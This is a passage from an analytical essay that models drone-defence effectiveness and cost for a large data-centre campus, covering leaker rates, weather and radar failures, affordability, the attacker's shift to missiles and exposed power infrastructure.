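| 100 | 2.6 | 12 | $1.4 million | $5 million |
| 300 | 7.7 | 212 | $1.4 million | $15 million |

The defence does well against 20 drones because the guns have time to fire repeatedly at the last few. Against 100, the pilots destroy 68 and the guns destroy another 20. Against 300, they still destroy 88 in total, and the other 212 fly past because the crews are already busy.

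In all three raids, the defender spends about $15,000–16,000 on ammunition for each drone destroyed, roughly a third of the drone's price. This cost-exchange ratio is a poor measure of the defence, because it is almost the same for a raid that did no damage as for one that probably wrecked the campus.

How likely is a raid of 300 drones? Russia launched 6,421 drones at Ukraine in night raids in November 2026, an average of 214 a night, according to a blogger's tally, Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026). The raids ranged from 96 to 707 drones, spread across the whole country. Iran launched 1,422 drones at the UAE in the first eight days of March, an average of 178 a day, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Sending 100 drones at one campus would have taken more than half of an average day's launches. Such a raid would be severe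 but possible.

A state's air defence would change these results more than anything the owner could buy. If it stopped drones at the rates Ukraine reported for the last week of November, only nine of 100 Shaheds, or 23 of 100 jets, would reach the campus, and the site's own weapons would stop nearly all of them. The site could also manage 300 Shaheds, since 27 would reach it. But of 300 jets, 68 would reach the site and about 28 would get past its weapons.

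Published models broadly support these results, though none estimates the cost of defending a real campus. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one drone swarm fighting another, and the defenders need about two drones for every effective attacker. The result here is similar if the owner doubles the number of pilots to 100, because each pilot then sends two interceptors and about one of 100 Shaheds gets through. In the same simulation, defenders whose weapons fall short of a critical range face a swarm that is in effect 10 to 100 times larger. The machine-gun turrets have this problem with jets, which cross a turret's whole range before the gun can finish with one target.

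*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) varies the number of defenders from 1 to 70 against 50 attackers to find the smallest number that almost always saves the protected asset. The answer depends on which of three models of losses the researchers use, and one of those models lets defenders exploit an effect that could not happen in reality, so an owner has reason to be wary of any seller who offers a single number.

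### Kill chance, warning time and speed

The next table changes one assumption at a time for a raid of 100 drones. The jets fly at 500 km/h, which leaves time for one interceptor per pilot and 12 gun bursts in all. For lack of a better figure, the table uses the same 68% chance for interceptors against jets, which is probably too high.

| Change | Leakers from 100 Shaheds | Leakers from 100 jets |
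|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 60 |
| Interceptors succeed 24% of the time | 56 | 82 |
| Radar detects the drones at 10 km | 46 | 94 |
| Radar detects the drones at 50 km | About 0 | 26 |
| 100 pilots instead of 50 | About 1 | 26 |
| Half the guns break down | 22 | 63 |
| One Iron Beam battery added, clear air | About 0 | 42–54 |
| Fog grounds the interceptors | 80 | 94 |

Warning time matters most. Detecting the drones at 50 km, the maximum range Rheinmetall claims for its Skynex radar, gives pilots four attempts at a Shahed instead of two. Against jets, it helps as much as doubling the number of pilots, which would cost about $13 million a year. A $1 million radar on a tall mast, or a link to the state's sensors, is therefore the best purchase on the list. However, a low-flying drone made of composites may not show up on any ground radar at 50 km.

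An attacker weakens the defence more by using faster drones than by using more of them. A hundred jet drones would get about as many warheads through as 150 Shaheds. The jets cost the attacker more, about $11.5 million at $115,000 each, and the defender needs roughly twice as many pilots to make the same number of interception attempts.

The laser looks good here, at $25 million for a battery. On a clear night, two lasers would stop the 12 Shaheds that the guns miss. But they make no difference in the last row of the table, the case where the site needs help.

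The guns look like poor value on a clear night. They cost about $26 million a year, including the purchase, and destroy at most 20 of the 100 Shaheds. The same money would pay for about 100 more pilots, who would stop nearly all of them. The reason to buy guns is fog, but two batteries would still let 80 Shaheds through. Stopping nearly all 100 with guns alone would take at least ten batteries, at about $790 million. An owner could reasonably buy one or two batteries to protect the most important plant and accept the risk of a large raid in fog.

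### Failures that come together

The leaker formula treats shots as independent, but fog, a lost radar or a tired crew can spoil many of them at once.

If interceptors succeed 85% of the time on clear nights and never in fog, and one night in five is foggy, their average success rate is 68%. With three attempts at each of 100 drones, the formula gives 3.3 leakers. The real average is about 20, because all 100 drones get through on a foggy night. The formula's result is too low by a factor of six, even though it uses the correct average success rate.

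President Zelensky said in October 2025 that overcast weather had cut the effectiveness of Ukraine's air defence by 20–30%, the Kyiv Independent reported. A gunner who can normally see 2 km through a scope sees only 100–200 metres in rain or snow. Yurii Ihnat, the air force spokesman, says that most of Ukraine's interception systems need visual contact with the target, whether by eye, camera or laser guidance, according to UA.News' *Fog Complicates Air Defense Operations, but Also Hinders Russian Drones*. Cold also hampers Ukraine's interceptors, whose lithium batteries performed badly at –20°C last winter (Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* (2026)).

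Ukrainian crews say that Russia times its launches for weather in which interceptors struggle, and some of their command posts keep a screen just for the forecast, according to Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*. Ihnat points out that fog also hinders Russian operators who steer by camera, but a drone can reach a campus without a camera by flying to its fixed coordinates.

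The radar is another shared weakness. If it fails for three minutes as a raid approaches, the Shaheds come 9 km closer before anyone sees them. Each pilot then has time for only one attempt instead of two, and the number of drones that get through rises from 12 to 46. Jet-powered drones would cover 25 km in the same time and could be over the site before the radar recovered. Several radars help only if they have separate power and data links.

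A tired crew's slow launch matters more as drones get faster. Pilots who take two minutes to launch instead of one still get both attempts at a Shahed. With the same delay, an interceptor would meet a jet-powered drone only 1.4 km from the middle of the campus, almost at the fence. A campus crew could be this slow, because its first raid might come after years of waiting and at four in the morning.

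Uncertainty about where the drones are is enough on its own to let some through. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), simulated defenders intercepted 99.9% of attackers over 5,000 runs when they knew every attacker's position. With imperfect detection, the same defence still stopped many attackers but suffered occasional breaches. The second result is closer to what a real campus would face.

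Timing can help the defender. If 300 Shaheds came in three well-spaced waves of 100, about 36 would get through instead of 212. The defenders would use 300 of their 500 interceptors. The guns nearest the attack would fire 21 of their 25 bursts and would be reloading when a fourth wave arrived. The simple formula leaves out these effects because it accounts for the number of drones in a raid but not when they arrive.

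### Affordable against the value of the campus

The defence costs $187 million to buy, or 0.4% of the $47 billion campus. Its yearly cost is $45 million, about 3.5% of the $1.3 billion yearly power bill reported by Wccftech. By these measures, the owner can clearly afford it.

Whether the defence is worth buying depends on the chance of a raid. Suppose 100 Shaheds would destroy a tenth of an undefended campus, causing $4.7 billion of damage. That is $47 million per drone, which may be too low for a hit that starts a fire. The wing of Yandex's Sasovo site that burned down had a capacity of about 12 megawatts, and 12 megawatts of Vera Rubin servers and buildings would cost about $560 million. If the defence stops 88% of the drones and prevents 88% of the damage, it pays for itself when the chance of such a raid is above about 1.1% a year.

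The true threshold is probably higher, because the first few hits tend to do the most harm. Two hits disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE. If the 12 leakers did half of all the damage, the threshold would rise to 1.9%. Under the original damage assumption, it would rise to about 1.5% if the campus cost $35 billion, Bernstein's figure, rather than Foxconn's $47 billion.

A campus in the Gulf passes all of these tests. About a month after the attacks on the Amazon sites, another damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. In Texas or Sweden, a raid of 100 attack drones would probably happen less than once a century in peacetime, so an owner there would do better to buy radar, reserve space for weapons and wait to buy them.

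Insurers may force a decision sooner. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes a source asking who will insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone can take out. A Shahed costs more than that, but an insurer could well make a defence like this one a condition of cover.

Todd Stein, an investor, thinks owners should instead reconsider how much they build in one place. In *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, Stein (2026) argues that they should compare sites on "risk-adjusted costs", including shutdowns and repairs after an attack, and that several smaller sites may then be cheaper than one large one. But defending five sites this way would cost $225 million a year, so the argument works best for owners who would otherwise leave a large site undefended.

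### Affordable against the attacker's spending

Counting only ammunition, the defender spends less than the attacker: $1.4 million to fight a raid that costs $5 million. Expensive interceptors would reverse this. America's Coyote costs $125,000 a shot, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, so 100 of them would cost $12.5 million.

The defender spends more than the attacker unless raids are frequent. The site spends $45 million a year on staying ready plus $1.4 million per raid, while the attacker spends $5 million per raid, so their spending is equal at about 12 or 13 raids of 100 drones a year. Few single sites will ever face that many, and one that did would take about 150 hits.

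This hardly matters for a single owner, and an attacker can afford many raids. Middle East Eye reported that Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, estimated that Iran's early attacks on the UAE cost Iran $177–360 million, including missiles. The same money would buy 35 to 72 raids of 100 Shaheds each.

The attacker's costs are more useful for working out how much a defence raises the cost of each hit. Without a defence, each hit costs the attacker about $50,000. If 12 drones get through from a $5 million raid, each hit costs about $420,000. CSIS made a similar calculation from Ukrainian data for late 2022 to the end of 2024 and got about $350,000 per target struck with a Shahed-type drone, assuming that each drone cost $35,000 and about 10% got through. By both estimates, a reasonably good defence makes hits seven to ten times as expensive.

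### Affordable for a country

Epoch AI expects five data centres of a gigawatt or more to come online in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Defending all five this way would cost $225 million a year. The United States, which has many things to protect besides data centres, may spend around $7.5 billion on counter-drone systems in 2026, according to an estimate in Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* (2025). Defending the five would take about 3% of that.

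Defending 500 sites in the same country, including power stations, refineries, substations, ports and the larger campuses, would cost about $22.5 billion a year, three times the whole counter-drone budget. It would also take 170,000 people and 1,000 Skynex batteries. On one recent order for four systems, Rheinmetall plans to deliver the first after 21 months.

Guns and trained crews would run short before interceptor drones did, because cities and armies would be asking for them too. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reports that the country built 100,000 interceptor drones in a year, and by May 2026 it was making more than 2,000 a day. At that rate, stocking 500 sites with 500 drones each would take about four months.

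A campus owner's ability to pay does not fix that shortage. If companies bid for guns and experienced pilots, a rich data centre might end up better defended than the power station that supplies it or the town next door. A government could require owners to pay for weapons on the government's priority list, or to let the campus's crews protect neighbouring sites. Interceptors suit protecting neighbours because they reach 20–30 km, while guns protect almost nothing beyond the fence.

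A country also gets more protection from its budget by placing interceptor crews along the drones' likely routes, where they defend everything behind them. If 500 sites each had their own defences, an attack on one would leave the other 499 defences idle. This is the strongest economic argument for area defence, and it explains why Ukraine deploys most of its crews that way.

### Missiles

Guns and interceptors, like concrete walls, could push an enemy to switch from drones to missiles if they stop enough drones. Fire Point, the Ukrainian manufacturer, says its long-range strike drone costs about €50,000 and its Flamingo cruise missile about €600,000, according to Oman Observer's *Targeting 'game changer' air defence system by 2027*. The missile costs 12 times as much, so if every missile got through, missiles would be cheaper per hit once the defence stopped more than about 92% of the drones.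 The threshold is similar using CSIS's figures, in which Russia's most cost-effective missile cost about $1 million per target struck. A $50,000 drone costs that much per hit when 95% fail. A missile also carries far more explosive, about 2,200 pounds on the Kh-22 compared with 110 on a Shahed, so the attacker might switch earlier.

These thresholds limit how much point defence is worth buying. The defence in the example stops 88 of 100 Shaheds, just below the level at which missiles become attractive to an attacker. Doubling the pilots would raise that to 99, but an enemy with enough missiles would have switched to them by then, so most of the extra spending would go on stopping drones the enemy was no longer sending.

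Missiles are scarce, which makes that ceiling less discouraging. Russia launched at least 159 cruise and ballistic missiles in November, by Owl Insight's count, or one missile for every 40 drones. Fire Point makes hundreds of drones a day but only three Flamingo missiles. An enemy forced to use missiles can make fewer attacks, and each missile it fires at a data centre is one it cannot fire at an air base or a power station. The Gulf is the exception, because Iran could switch to missiles more easily than Russia or Ukraine. It launched 246 at the UAE in the first eight days of March, or one for every six drones.

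The campus's weapons would do little against missiles. Skynex guns have shot down two cruise missiles, so they offer some protection from those. Neither guns nor interceptor drones can stop a ballistic missile, which takes a Patriot or something similar. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* recommends judging such interceptors by the loss they prevent. By that measure, a $4 million Patriot is cheap protection for a data hall worth hundreds of millions. But the state owns the Patriots and decides what they cover.

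### Power lines and substations outside the fence

Data centres also depend on local power, water and data lines, as the Modern War Institute notes, and weapons at the fence do not protect those. In Moscow on 18 August, a fire broke out at a power station during a Ukrainian drone attack, though its cause has not been established. The station supplied one of Russia's main internet hubs, and thousands of websites had problems although the hub was undamaged, Digi24 reports. Attackers can also use guns, as in 2022, when gunmen damaged two substations in North Carolina and cut off about 45,000 customers for days, according to Stein.

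The loss would be smaller than from a direct hit because the servers would survive. But if $30 billion of computing hardware lasts five years, it loses about $16 million in value every day, whether or not it is running. Twelve days without power would cost more than buying the whole defence.

Interceptor drones help a little here. On the example site, the first interceptor meets a Shahed about 11 km from the middle of the campus, so the crews would get one attempt at a Shahed heading for a substation 10 km away on the side it approaches from. With detection at 50 km, they would get three attempts, while crews using guns, lasers or microwave weapons would get none.

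Spare transformers, a second grid connection from another direction and on-site generators would do more. Some of the largest planned campuses are moving that way for other reasons. One in rural Utah would have its own 9-gigawatt gas power station, according to the Modern War Institute, though its dedicated pipeline would still run outside the fence. On-site generation gives the point defence more to protect, and generators and fuel are at least as easy to damage as a data hall. The owner would pay for the same guns either way, but with generation on site they would also protect the power supply.
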